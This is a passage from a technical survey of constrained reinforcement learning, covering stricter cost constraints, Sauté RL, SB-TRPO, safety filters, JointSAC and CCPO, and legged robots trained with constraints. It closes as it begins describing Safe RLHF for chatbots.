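A limit on average cost can allow violations in individual episodes even when neither the policy nor the environment is random. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained controllers for a simulated double pendulum under such a limit. The controllers trained with CPO and a Lagrangian method favored reward from some starting positions and safety from others. Average cost stayed within the limit, but in some test episodes the pendulum behaved much as it would have if the controller had been trained with no constraint.

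Wagner and colleagues object to setting a positive limit on violations. If any violation is a catastrophe, no such limit is acceptable, and it becomes a setting that a designer tunes to help the algorithm learn. They found that the amount of violation needed for learning to progress ranged from about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks to well below 1 on tasks with speed limits.

### Stricter constraints

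Let Z be the total cost of an episode. The usual constraint is E[Z] ≤ d, and there are several stricter ones:

- A chance constraint, Pr(Z > d) ≤ δ, limits the share of episodes that exceed d.
- A limit on conditional value at risk applies to the average of the worst outcomes. For the worst 1 − α of episodes, it requires min over ν of { ν + E[max(0, Z − ν)] / (1 − α) } ≤ d.
- An almost-sure constraint, Pr(Z ≤ d) = 1, applies to every episode, except for events of probability zero.
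- A state-wise constraint requires the cost of each step to stay within a limit ξ, again with probability 1. For collisions, ξ would be 0.

Suppose that every trip on the fast route costs exactly 4 and that d is 1.

| Constraint | Largest share of fast trips | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 1 | 25% | 7 |
| Chance of exceeding 1 at most 5% | 5% | 6.2 |
| Average of the worst tenth at most 1 | 2.5% | 6.1 |
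| Never more than 1 in an episode | 0% | 6 |
| No collision at any step | 0% | 6 |

In the third row, the worst tenth of episodes includes all the fast trips, so the average cost over that tenth is 4p/0.1, or 40p. The chance constraint does not depend on how bad a bad episode is, so it would still allow 5% of trips to take the fast route if each of those trips cost 400.

### Converting them to expected costs

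Some of these constraints fit a CMDP after a change to the cost or the state. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes a common approximation for the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. That probability is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so an ordinary CMDP limit on the expected number also limits the probability.

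The approximation can be much stricter than a chance constraint. If a robot spends 50 steps in a danger area each time it crosses one, keeping the expected number of unsafe steps at 0.05 allows one crossing in 1,000 episodes, while a 5% chance constraint would allow one in 20. The designer can get the exact probability by assigning a cost of 1 to only the first unsafe step and adding a state variable that records whether it has happened. But this brings back the rare, all-or-nothing costs that Canary avoids.

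Conditional value at risk requires a state that includes the total cost so far. For a fixed ν, the algorithm can add max(0, Z − ν) as an ordinary cost at the end of the episode, but it must also search for the best ν.

### Sauté RL and the remaining budget

For almost-sure constraints, Sauté RL adds the remaining cost budget to the state. Costs are never negative, so an episode that has exceeded its limit can't recover. Keeping the total within d is therefore the same as never spending more than what is left. The method tracks the budget z with

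z₀ = d and z′ = (z − C)/γ_C,

where C is the cost of the latest step and γ_C is the discount factor for costs, which Sootla and colleagues set to 1 in their experiments. A robot with a budget of three collisions has z = 1 after two of them and falls below zero at the fourth. From then on it receives a penalty of n at every step instead of its usual reward. This leaves an ordinary MDP with no multiplier, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train on it.

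With an infinite penalty, any optimal policy whose expected loss is finite also solves the almost-sure problem. In practice the penalty n has to be finite, so violations are penalized but no longer ruled out. If an action gains 4 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding the budget, the robot should take it unless the total penalty is more than about 4,000. On the double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it again. Sootla and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical problems.

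On a simpler pendulum, versions of PPO, TRPO and the off-policy method SAC stayed within a budget of 30 in all 100 test episodes, while the Lagrangian methods and CPO sometimes exceeded it. A policy with no violations in 100 episodes could still have a true violation rate of about 3%. On a Safety Gym course with the point robot, a few episodes went over budget, and in a few others the robot gave up much of its reward to stay safe.

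The extra state variable also lets one policy work under many limits. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy on random budgets from 5 to 100 and could choose the budget at test time. When they removed the variable, the policy for the double pendulum left much of its budget unused because its input no longer included the amount remaining. However, each additional constraint adds a number to the state and may increase the amount of experience needed. Sauté RL also does not prevent violations during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) proposes to reduce them by adjusting the starting budget as training proceeds.

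A ban on all violations needs no extra state variable. If costs are never negative, an expected total cost of zero means that, with probability one, no cost ever occurs. The problem is therefore an ordinary CMDP with a cost limit of zero, but standard methods have trouble solving it.

### Why a limit of zero is hard

When the limit is zero, no policy is strictly feasible, meaning that none can have a cost below the limit, so a Lagrangian method can only raise its multiplier. The multiplier keeps rising as long as the policy gives dangerous actions even a small probability. Wagner and colleagues note that performance then depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value, since the method cannot correct one that is too high.

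Long episodes make the problem worse. If a robot has a 0.1% chance of a violation at each step, only 37% of its 1,000-step episodes will be free of violations. To reach 99%, it must reduce the chance per step to about 0.001%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) add in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* that algorithms given only an episode's total cost have difficulty finding the actions responsible.

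CPO can also fail by teaching the robot to avoid its task. Wagner and colleagues prove this for an example with two decisions. In warehouse terms, the robot first decides whether to enter an aisle, which earns a reward, and then whether to hurry, which causes collisions. The best policy always enters and never hurries. But as long as the robot sometimes hurries, entering less often also reduces collisions. Because collisions remain above the limit of zero, CPO keeps taking recovery steps and never makes the robot enter more often than at the start.

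### SB-TRPO

SB-TRPO, from December 2025, avoids this by settling for a fraction β of the possible cost reduction. Its ideal update is to

maximise J(π)

subject to J_C(π) ≤ J_C(π_k) − β ( J_C(π_k) − c* )

and average KL divergence between π and π_k ≤ δ,

where π_k is the current policy and c* is the lowest cost that any policy in the trust region can achieve. With β = 1, this is CPO with a limit of zero. Wagner and colleagues used β = 0.75, which leaves some room in each update for improving reward.

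The table applies both rules to the aisle example, using linear approximations. The robot starts with a 50% chance of entering and a 50% chance of hurrying once inside. The trust region is a circle of radius 0.1 centered on these starting probabilities.

| Updates | CPO: enters | CPO: hurries | SB-TRPO: enters | SB-TRPO: hurries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 49% | 40% |
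| 3 | 29% | 29% | 52% | 20% |
| 5 | 15% | 15% | 60% | 2% |

Each early SB-TRPO step mostly reduces the chance that the robot hurries. This makes entering less dangerous, so the robot can enter more often. After five updates, the robot trained with SB-TRPO collides less often than the one trained with CPO and enters four times as often.

For finite problems and exact updates, Wagner and colleagues prove that the cost converges to the lowest achievable level. If β is below 1, the reward also converges to the best available at that cost. The practical algorithm computes one step that raises reward and another that lowers cost, then blends them, giving the cost step just enough weight to achieve a fraction β of its cost reduction. Suppose the reward step would raise cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 2. With β = 0.75, the update must lower cost by 1.5, so the cost step gets a weight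 of 5/6.

The experiments used seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 20 million steps per run. The navigation tasks were at level 2, the most crowded. All ten rival methods had a cost limit of zero. In the table, the first number is the "safe reward", the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero. The second is the share of episodes without a violation.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | P3O |
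|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Circle | 7.5 / 99% | 0.96 / 99% | 11 / 81% | 7.1 / 94% |
| Point, Push | 0.33 / 79% | −1.2 / 77% | −0.49 / 78% | 0.23 / 78% |
| Car, Push | 0.38 / 71% | −1.3 / 93% | −0.19 / 89% | 0.29 / 76% |
| Point, Goal | 1.6 / 68% | −1.3 / 86% | 0.09 / 79% | −0.02 / 64% |
| Car, Goal | 1.4 / 66% | −0.73 / 82% | 0.23 / 75% | 0.36 / 52% |
| Hopper, speed limit | 860 / 100% | 880 / 100% | 72 / 60% | 110 / 98% |
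| Swimmer, speed limit | 48 / 98% | −3.8 / 99% | 1.3 / 33% | 94 / 88% |

CPO had many episodes without violations, but its reward was often negative. Videos show its car moving back and forth near the centre of the circle and its swimmer sometimes staying in place or going backwards. SB-TRPO earned a positive reward on every task.

SB-TRPO did not eliminate violations, though. On the two Goal tasks, about a third of episodes still had at least one, and the average cost was 18. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding other safeguards before deployment. They also assume that training happens in a simulator or another controlled setting, so SB-TRPO is not designed to keep the robot safe while it learns.

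The comparison somewhat favours SB-TRPO, because its β came from a small search on these tasks while the other methods used default settings. Wagner and colleagues also tested four older methods with a limit of 15. With that limit, RCPO, a Lagrangian method, had a safe reward of 1.0 on Point's Goal task and 71% of its episodes were free of violations, not far from SB-TRPO's 1.6 and 68%. The looser limit gave much worse results on other tasks. CPO's share of violation-free episodes on the Circle task fell from 99% to 54%, and with the swimmer, none of the four methods avoided violations in more than 1% of episodes.

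SB-TRPO's main version uses recorded costs instead of a cost critic, which avoids the critic's tendency to underestimate costs. But recorded costs provide little warning of near misses, and a robot can be heading for an unavoidable collision before it has incurred any cost.

### Safe now and safe later

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 10 metres from a wall, it has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. A limit on the cost of the current step would take effect too late.

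Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the expected future cost from every state the robot visits. If an action guarantees a violation T steps later, and that violation has a cost of 1, the action's expected discounted future cost is at least γᵀ. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.1 rules out any action that guarantees a violation within about 229 steps.

Control engineers approach the problem through reachability analysis. They define a safety margin g(s), such as the distance to the nearest wall, which is negative in unsafe states. They then compute the smallest margin that the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible. The states where this value is at least zero form the viability kernel, from which the robot can stay safe forever. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, give a discounted version that a learning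 algorithm can use. Without outside disturbances, it is

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), maxₐ E[V(s′)] }.

This value function takes a minimum instead of adding up rewards as an ordinary value function does, so good steps cannot offset a bad one, such as a crash.

A barrier function h gives a test for each action. It is non-negative in the states the engineer wants to stay in, and the controller allows an action only if

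h(s′) ≥ (1 − α) h(s),

where α is between 0 and 1. For the car, h could be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. With α = 0.1 and 10 metres to spare, the next step may use up at most one metre. The permitted loss shrinks with the margin, so h never becomes negative, provided that some permitted action is always available.

### Filters and what they need to know

A safety filter applies such a test to each action the trained policy selects. If the action fails, the filter replaces it with the nearest safe action or switches to a backup policy. The filter can also protect a robot during training, even if the task policy has learned nothing about safety.

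To apply the barrier test, the filter needs a model of the robot and its surroundings that can predict the next state before the robot moves. Exact reachability analysis also needs a value for every state, which is impossible when each state is a long list of numbers, as with the linear program. Zhang and colleagues list filters that depend on known dynamics or a hand-designed energy function. They also list filters that learn a simple linear model from past experience, and these are only as reliable as the model's predictions.

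Filters can also reduce performance. The nearest safe action may be poor for the task, and a task policy that ignores safety can keep pushing against the safety boundary. Rao and colleagues describe the result as jittery motion. Zhang and colleagues warn that a robot with separate task and recovery policies can get stuck at that boundary.

### Learning safety and the task together

JointSAC, which Rao and colleagues introduced in October 2026, trains one policy with both aims. A safety critic estimates the smallest margin the policy will have in future, and this estimate, multiplied by a large number K, caps the value of future reward. If the policy is going to leave the safe region, the cap keeps this value negative however much reward the policy would collect.

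For a safe policy, the cap should be too high to matter. In the theory for finite problems, this requires K to be at least

(2 − γ) R / ( (1 − γ) m ),

where R is the largest reward per step and m is the smallest margin that any of the safe policies leaves. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and m = 0.1, K must be at least 1,010. If a safe policy passes right along the boundary, m is zero and no finite K is enough, much like the multiplier under a cost limit of zero.

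Rao and colleagues tested JointSAC on 11 tasks with an adversary that disturbed the robot, using 1,500 test episodes per task. Its average cost was at most 0.03 on every task. A safety filter also kept average costs low, at most 0.35, but it earned less reward than JointSAC on ten of the 11 tasks. On one task with a two-legged walker and a speed limit, the filter earned a reward of 576, compared with 2,057 for JointSAC. PPO-Lagrangian was erratic, with an average cost of 153 on one of the HalfCheetah tasks.

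These results show that a learned policy can come very close to zero violations without a model of the robot's dynamics. But JointSAC needs a continuous safety margin and full information about the state, and none of the tasks involved finding hazards at a distance. The proof of safety does not cover neural networks, and K must be tuned by hand.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, November 2026) tests its method, CCPO, on navigation. CCPO learns a risk function that is zero only where the policy will never cause a violation. In its simplest form, the risk is the expected value of γᴺ, where γ is the discount factor and N is the number of steps until the first violation. The risk therefore rises as the robot approaches danger. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.37 when a crash is 100 steps away and 0.90 when a crash is 10 steps away.

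Each CCPO update combines a direction that raises reward with one that lowers risk. If the two conflict, it removes from each the part that works against the other. Hao and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and a small enough step, such an update both raises reward and lowers risk, unless the directions are exactly opposite.

In an emergency-braking test, CCPO stopped safely from all 15 starting states. Its score on a measure of braking effort and speed, where lower is better, was on average 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also stopped safely, but its score was 39% above the optimum. The next table shows episode violation rates and returns on Safety-Gymnasium courses, averaged over five seeds.

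| Robot, Goal task | CCPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 4.9% / 23.7 | 50.2% / 22.4 | 46.5% / 19.3 |
| Car | 0.5% / 28.6 | 46.9% / 12.7 | 48.5% / 25.8 |
| Doggo | 0.3% / 25.1 | 4.8% / 25.7 | 3.3% / 21.9 |
| Racing car | 4.5% / 13.9 | 26.1% / 17.7 | 17.6% / 3.3 |

Doggo's result is the most striking, since earlier constrained methods had trouble getting it to walk around hazards. However, CPO earned slightly more reward with Doggo and had a violation rate below 5%, so the test conditions probably explain part of the success. The older methods' high violation rates on other robots are also hard to interpret, since those methods may have met a positive limit on average cost.

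### Harms that suit an average limit

Many costs are tolerable in small amounts. Wagner and colleagues accept limits on expected cost for wear and the use of resources such as a battery, and Zhang and colleagues recommend limiting total energy use over whole episodes. For costs like these, a strict constraint would reduce reward for little benefit. Wachi and colleagues note that almost-sure constraints usually lower reward, and Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that they can be too restrictive. A robot may need both an average limit on energy use and a strict limit on collisions with people.

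Even for serious harm, a limit of exactly zero may be impossible to meet. A person can step in front of a moving robot too late for it to stop, so the only policy with no risk may be to stay still. A company could instead limit the expected number of injuries to one per million deliveries. This is still a limit on an average, but it is more realistic than zero. However, showing with 95% confidence that a policy meets this limit would take about three million deliveries without an injury, far more than a company could run before putting the robot to use.

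## Walking robots trained with constraints

Engineers who train walking robots mostly set limits they can check within minutes, such as how fast a joint may turn or how much power the legs may use. Their robots are the strongest evidence that constrained reinforcement learning works for bodies with many joints. The policy learns in a simulator, where falls do no damage, and then runs on the real robot without further training. Because no simulator is exact, the engineers randomly vary the simulated robot's mass, friction and sensor noise so that the policy can't rely on any one set of values.

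Training walking robots with constraints goes back at least to *Guided Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020), which adapted PPO to handle constraints and trained a controller for ANYmal, a 33 kg four-legged robot. An example from February 2026 uses a small humanoid.

### A humanoid with an energy limit

In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained BRUCE, a humanoid robot that is 70 cm tall and weighs 4.8 kg, to walk using little energy. The policy controls ten leg joints while the arms stay fixed. Its input is 600 numbers, made up of the last 15 readings of the commanded speed, a clock signal, the joints' positions and speeds, the body's tilt and rotation, and the previous action. It outputs target joint angles 100 times a second, and a simple motor controller converts them into torques.

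The reward has twelve weighted terms. The largest weights are for walking at the commanded speed and for having the right foot on the ground at the right time. Smaller terms reward an upright body and penalise hard footfalls, jerky actions and collisions between the robot's own limbs. There are two constraints:

- Energy: the cost of a step is the mechanical power of the leg motors, which is torque times joint speed, added up over the joints without regard to sign. For walking at 0.1 metres per second, the limit is 60 joules per 24-second episode, or 2.5 watts on average.
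- Symmetry: the cost compares the policy's action in each state with its action in the left-right mirror image of that state. The average squared difference may be at most 0.05.

Strictly speaking, the second is not a CMDP cost, because it depends on what the policy would do in a state the robot is not in.

The algorithm is PPO-Lagrangian, with both multipliers starting at zero. The paper prints the multiplier update with the wrong sign, which would lower the penalty on energy use whenever the robot used too much. For energy, the algorithm uses recorded costs instead of a cost critic, which Huang and colleagues found worked about as well. The discount factor for energy is only 0.90, so energy used a quarter of a second later counts for less than a tenth of its full weight, and the algorithm hardly has to predict future energy use.

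The simulator ran 8,192 copies of BRUCE at once, and each update used over two hours of simulated walking. A run of 2,000 updates used about 1.6 billion time steps. Training usually converged in about four hours on a computer with one consumer graphics card.

### The limit compared with a penalty

Huang and colleagues also trained BRUCE with ordinary PPO and an energy penalty in the reward. They tried nine penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1. Low weights barely reduced energy use and high weights made the robot fall often, so none gave a satisfactory balance. Averaged over ten random seeds, the constrained version settled at 60 joules and rarely fell. It reached about the same energy use when they changed the multiplier's step size from 0.001 to 0.01 or 0.1.

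This is good evidence that the constrained version is easier to tune, but it doesn't show why. The PPO runs kept a fixed weight on symmetry, whereas ECO adjusted its weight during training. PPO's energy penalty also shared the reward's discount factor of 0.994. A penalty that started at zero and grew on a fixed schedule might have worked too, since it would also have let the robot learn to walk before saving energy.

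Choosing the limit also took a search. The robot trained with PPO used about 100 joules per episode, so Huang and colleagues tried limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules. They chose 60, the lowest limit at which the robot learned to stay upright about as quickly as with PPO. A finer search found that 50 could also work. But an engineer knows where to start the search and understands what a limit of 60 joules means before training begins.

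The table gives the average motor power in watts at a target speed of 0.1 metres per second. MuJoCo and Gazebo are simulators that were not used to train the policies. Model predictive control, the traditional alternative to learning, plans a short way ahead using equations for the robot's motion.

| Setting | Model predictive control | PPO with energy penalty | ECO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | – | 3.13 | 2.20 |
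| MuJoCo | – | 2.82 | 2.00 |
| Gazebo | 9.27 | 3.15 | 2.37 |
| Real robot | 9.12 | 3.91 | 1.75 |

On the real robot, ECO used 5.2 times less power than model predictive control and 2.2 times less than PPO. These averages cover ten runs of ten seconds each, which Huang and colleagues selected so that the three methods walked at similar speeds. The paper's headline figures of 6 and 2.3 come from a graph of single runs. In the Gazebo simulator, ECO withstood pushes about as well as PPO and better than model predictive control.

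ECO stayed within 2.5 watts in all four settings, but it sometimes exceeded the limit at higher speeds. At 0.2 metres per second in Gazebo, it used 3.5 watts, above the limit of 3.3.

The robot saved energy by walking with straighter knees, stepping more lightly and bobbing less, although the reward had no term for straight knees. The saving in battery power may differ from the figures above, because a motor holding a bent knee in place draws current but produces no mechanical power, so it adds nothing to the cost.

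When Huang and colleagues added limits on self-collision, foot clearance, and how fast the feet move while touching the ground, the robot fell sooner, and none of the three algorithms they tried met the self-collision limit. With only an energy constraint, the robot walked unnaturally. They settled on two constraints and left the rest in the reward.

### Barriers

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) went much further in replacing rewards with constraints. They used three reward terms and 11 constraints to train six four-legged robots and one humanoid, with masses from 11 to 135 kg. Some constraints limit how often something happens. For example, the robot's trunk or thighs may touch the ground on at most 2.5% of steps. Others limit an average, such as how fast a foot slides while it is on the ground.

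Their algorithm builds on interior-point policy optimisation (IPO), which replaces each constraint with a barrier. It maximises

J(π) + (1/t) Σ log( dᵢ − J_Cᵢ(π) ),

where t sets how sharp the barrier is. The logarithm falls without bound as a cost approaches its limit. For the two-route warehouse robot, the objective is 6 + 4p + log(1 − 4p)/t, which is highest when the expected cost is 1 − 1/t. With t = 10, the robot has a cost of 0.9 and earns 6.9, compared with the true optimum of 7. With t = 100, it earns 6.99. The barrier acts like a multiplier of 1/(t × margin), which rises automatically as the margin shrinks. It also breaks the tie between the routes, which a fixed penalty can't do.

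A logarithmic barrier works only while the cost is below the limit, because a negative number has no logarithm, and an untrained robot breaks most of its limits. Kim and colleagues therefore give each violated constraint a temporary limit slightly above the current cost. If the limit is 1 and the cost is 5, the temporary limit might be 5.02. Because the cost is then very close to the temporary limit, the barrier pushes it down, and the temporary limit moves down with it.

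All seven simulated robots stayed within their limits, though this depended on the barrier's settings. With the barrier setting t at 1,000, the barrier was weak and unwanted body motion reached 0.45, above the limit of 0.35. Widening the temporary limits had almost the same effect.

Two of the four-legged robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, then walked outdoors over stairs, loose planks and slippery hills. Kim and colleagues recorded about 25 minutes of Raibo's sensor data to check three of the constraints. The costs for joint angle, speed and torque were 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002, well within the limits of 0.025. This is more impressive because the constraints applied to a different policy, a "teacher" that had access to exact information from the simulator. The policy on the robot learned to imitate the teacher using only the robot's own sensors.

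### Penalties

*Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion* (Lee, Schroth and colleagues, 2023), from Marco Hutter's group at ETH Zürich, compared the available algorithms on a single problem. The researchers trained a simulated ANYmal to walk on flat ground without any joint turning faster than 6 radians per second, and they wanted no violations. The table gives the reward and the number of violations per episode for the first setting they tried and for the one they judged best.

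| Algorithm | First setting | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring the limit | 25.0 / 533 | – |
| P3O | 25.2 / 61.8 | 24.1 / 0.96 |
| P3O, normalised | 24.1 / 0.49 | 24.1 / 0.49 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.7 / 0.02 | 23.7 / 0.99 |
| IPO, normalised | 25.0 / 2.6 | 24.7 / 1.3 |
| CRPO | 25.0 / 7.4 | 22.3 / 0.96 |
| FOCOPS | 4.6 / 0.10 | 22.7 / 15.8 |

Each CRPO update improves the reward if the cost is within the limit and reduces the cost otherwise. P3O penalises only the predicted excess over the limit. Normalised P3O rescales the reward and cost advantages to the same size, so a penalty weight of 1 always gives them equal influence. It worked on the first attempt, whereas ordinary P3O needed weights of up to 120.

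With a limit of zero, however, P3O is hardly a constrained method, because the cost can't fall below the limit and the penalty almost never switches off. The winning method is in effect a fixed penalty with its own critic and good scaling. A well-scaled penalty can therefore work very well when the aim is zero violations.

In two of the PPO-Lagrangian trials, the multiplier never changed, so it was also a fixed penalty. One of these robots earned only 1.8. The other earned 25.05 with 4.4 violations, so it walked well but broke the limit more often than the best adaptive version did.

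Lee and colleagues then trained a robot with wheels on its four legs to cross rough ground and tested it on a real block 20 cm high. They report fewer constraint violations with normalised P3O than with PPO and hand-tuned penalties.

### Early termination

*CaT* (2024) introduced Constraints as Terminations, in which each constraint violation gives the robot some probability of losing all its future reward, as if the episode had ended. The method uses neither a multiplier nor a penalty. If a robot receives a reward of 1 per step and γ is 0.99, its discounted future reward is about 100, so a violation with a 10% chance of termination reduces its expected return by about 10. The method needs only small changes to PPO, but it works only if rewards are positive, since otherwise the robot would gain by ending the episode.

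The loss is a share of the robot's expected reward, so it is small early in training, when the robot can barely walk. This presumably helps the robot avoid learning to stand still.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Bolt, a two-legged robot with no arms, three motors per leg and feet that each touch the ground at a single point. The reward covers only how well Bolt follows the commanded speed and turning rate. Eleven constraints cover the other requirements, including limits on torque and body tilt and a rule that exactly one foot is on the ground.

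The real Bolt walked forwards about as fast as a human walks, relative to its leg length. It recovered after someone pulled away the carpet it was walking on, and Roux and colleagues pushed it more than 300 times to measure how hard a push it could take. They also got it to jump more than 50 times in a row by replacing the one-foot rule with one that allowed either no feet or both on the ground, and then retraining. However, it drifted from its commanded speed, especially when moving fast.

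The constraints were not enough to make the policy work on the real robot. Roux and colleagues found that Bolt collapsed immediately if the simulator left out joint friction, and that the simulator also had to include motor delays. They did not compare Constraints as Terminations with a penalty.

PPO-Lagrangian and CRPO try to solve the CMDP directly, and IPO approximates the solution while staying within the constraints. P3O can solve a CMDP if its penalty is large enough. *CaT* describes its method as a departure from classical constrained reinforcement learning. The method turns the problem into an ordinary MDP in which a violation brings a chance of termination, and the designer sets that probability instead of a penalty weight.

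### Fewer weights to tune

The main benefit these engineers describe is convenience, because constraints leave fewer reward weights to tune. Kim and colleagues report that earlier walking controllers had between 6 and 14 reward terms and that tuning the weights often took months. Their method has three reward terms, and they changed only one weight when they moved from one robot to another. Lee and colleagues used constraints to replace seven penalty terms whose weights ranged from 0.01 to 10.

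The limits have physical units, so an engineer who wants the robot to lift its feet by 10 cm sets that constraint to 10 cm. Software can read the limits on joint speed and torque from the file that describes the robot. Kim and colleagues changed the robot's gait from a trot to a bound, or made it crawl under an obstacle, by changing constraints but not rewards.

Some tuning remains. Kim and colleagues set a few of their limits by looking at training logs, and BRUCE still has twelve reward weights.

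### Why these robots succeed and Doggo did not

Doggo, the four-legged robot in Safety Gym, rarely reached its targets while staying within its cost limit. It has 12 controls, as does each of Kim and colleagues' robots, so its body can't be the reason.

One difference is the amount of training. BRUCE and the robots of Kim and colleagues each trained for about 1.6 billion steps, whereas Doggo had 100 million in 2019. This may explain the different results, but none of these papers tested it by training the same robot under the same constraints with much less data. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) is a counterexample. Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues trained a six-legged robot with wheels to stand up from many starting positions, using one simulated robot for a million iterations. They used constraints instead of a reward, and a Lagrangian method that reuses old experience. The real robot stood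 up from all 19 positions they tried.

Whether an algorithm learns also depends on when the constraint applies. Ishihara and colleagues tested this directly by training several algorithms to balance a pendulum under a limit on its angle. When the limit applied only at the last step of an episode, PPO-Lagrangian and Constraints as Terminations failed to learn. Both also failed on the standing-up task, where most constraints apply at the end. Two off-policy Lagrangian methods learned the pendulum task whether the limit applied at every step or only at the last.

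Costs such as power and joint speed also give a signal from the start of training. The PPO-trained ANYmal broke its speed limit 533 times per episode, so a learning algorithm had plenty of violations to learn from. BRUCE's self-collisions were more like Doggo's scattered hazards, and no algorithm learned to keep them within the limit. Huang and colleagues suspect that the joint angles in the robot's input made it hard to work out where its limbs were.

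Most of these constraints are also compatible with walking well. Normalised P3O eliminated nearly all of ANYmal's violations and reduced its reward by only 3%. A robot that uses less power or keeps its joints within range can still walk where it is told, whereas Doggo had to leave the direct path to its target. The search for BRUCE's energy limit partly tests this explanation, because the robot had more trouble staying upright when the limit was too tight.

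Training in a simulator also helps because violations cause no harm, and Kim and colleagues state that safe exploration is not important there. This explains why engineers can accept these methods, but it does not explain why the final policies are better, because Doggo was trained in a simulator too.

The most important difference may be that a person or another program tells these robots which way to go and how fast, so they only have to move their legs accordingly. Their success shows that constraints can work on robots with many joints, but it gives little evidence about whether a walking robot can learn to steer around people.

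A method that eventually trains a working policy can still produce a robot that stands still under different settings. In the first setting that Lee and colleagues tried, PPO-Lagrangian had almost no violations but a reward of 1.7, a result much like Doggo's in 2019. ANYmal walked only after they changed the multiplier's starting value.

### Learning on the real robot

A policy that meets its limits in simulation may still break them on a real machine. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, warn that these violations are unpredictable. On their six-legged robot, the learned policy only proposes joint movements. A second program then uses a model of the robot to calculate torques within the motors' limits, much like a safety filter. Engineers can add constraints to this program after training, such as one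 to reduce slipping.

Training on the real robot from the start would remove the gap between simulator and machine, but every constraint violation during training would then happen on the physical robot. In October 2025, *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* judged that no method could yet guarantee near-zero violations. It counted only two robots that had learned to walk in the real world. One had six legs, which kept it from falling, and the other had four and needed a separate policy to get up after falls.

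Some of the evidence for this judgement describes robots after training rather than during it. The paper cites about 1,300 violations per 1,000 episodes for IPO and 960 for CRPO, which match the results of Lee and colleagues for their final policies.

The paper then reports a result that comes close to what it says was missing. Its method, ROGER, changes the weights on reward and penalties at every step. With one constraint, the weight on the reward is

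1 − (penalty / threshold)²,

and the penalty gets the rest. For a robot with a tilt threshold of 10 degrees, a tilt of 5 degrees leaves the reward with a weight of 75%, and a tilt of 10 degrees leaves it with none. The estimate of the tilt includes a margin for the robot's random exploration.

In simulation, a 60-kg four-legged robot trained with ROGER exceeded its tilt threshold once in 50,000 steps. When trained with a carefully tuned fixed penalty, it exceeded the threshold three times in 25,000 steps, and with CRPO it had no violations, but with both methods it walked at about 0.3 metres per second, compared with 0.6 for ROGER. With a Lagrangian method, the estimated probability of a violation was 2%.

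The real robot then learned to walk from scratch in five trials of about an hour each. It never fell, its tilt stayed below 10 degrees, and it reached 0.3 metres per second after about 40 minutes. The robot dragged a frame with slack ropes in case it fell, but the frame did not help it balance.

This is a real advance on learning with falls, but the problem was much simpler than BRUCE's. The controller moved eight joints in a repeating rhythm without using sensor feedback. The only constraints were on tilt, and ROGER reweights the reward instead of solving a CMDP. When the researchers used it to train a neural network on a simulated one-legged hopper, which is much less stable, they could not rule out falls.

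The remote-controlled car that Vignola and colleagues trained in 2026 is a later example of safe learning on real hardware, but it had wheels and did not learn from scratch.

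## Language models trained with a learned cost

Engineers can write formulas for costs such as a robot's tilt or a motor's power because sensors can measure them, but nobody has a formula for whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Language models are therefore a good test of the objection that constraints only move the alignment problem (getting an AI system to act as its users intend).

Ray and colleagues had answered this objection by proposing to learn the cost from human data. They conjectured, without testing either claim, that such a cost would transfer between tasks better than a reward, and that separating "dos" from "don'ts" would make safety requirements easier to learn by narrowing the set of possibilities the algorithm searches.

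### Carrying a constraint to a new task

Later experiments give some support to the conjecture about transfer. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) learned constraints with a simulated ant, then applied them to a point robot, which had a different reward, and to an ant with two disabled legs. Only the agents that used these constraints performed as well as an expert. Agents that used constraints from two simpler methods earned less than an agent that ignored constraints.

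*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) is a more direct test because it also tried methods that infer a reward. It inferred constraints from examples of safe driving in which the drivers had different, unknown goals. The constraints led to safe driving on new tasks, whereas the methods that inferred a reward often performed poorly. The tasks were simple simulations, however, and harmful text is much harder to define than safe driving.

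### Separate judgements of help and harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, learned a cost for a chatbot. They built on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare two responses to the same prompt and a reward model is trained to score the preferred one higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to write responses that score highly. The state is the text so far, an action is the next word or part of a word, and an episode is one response.

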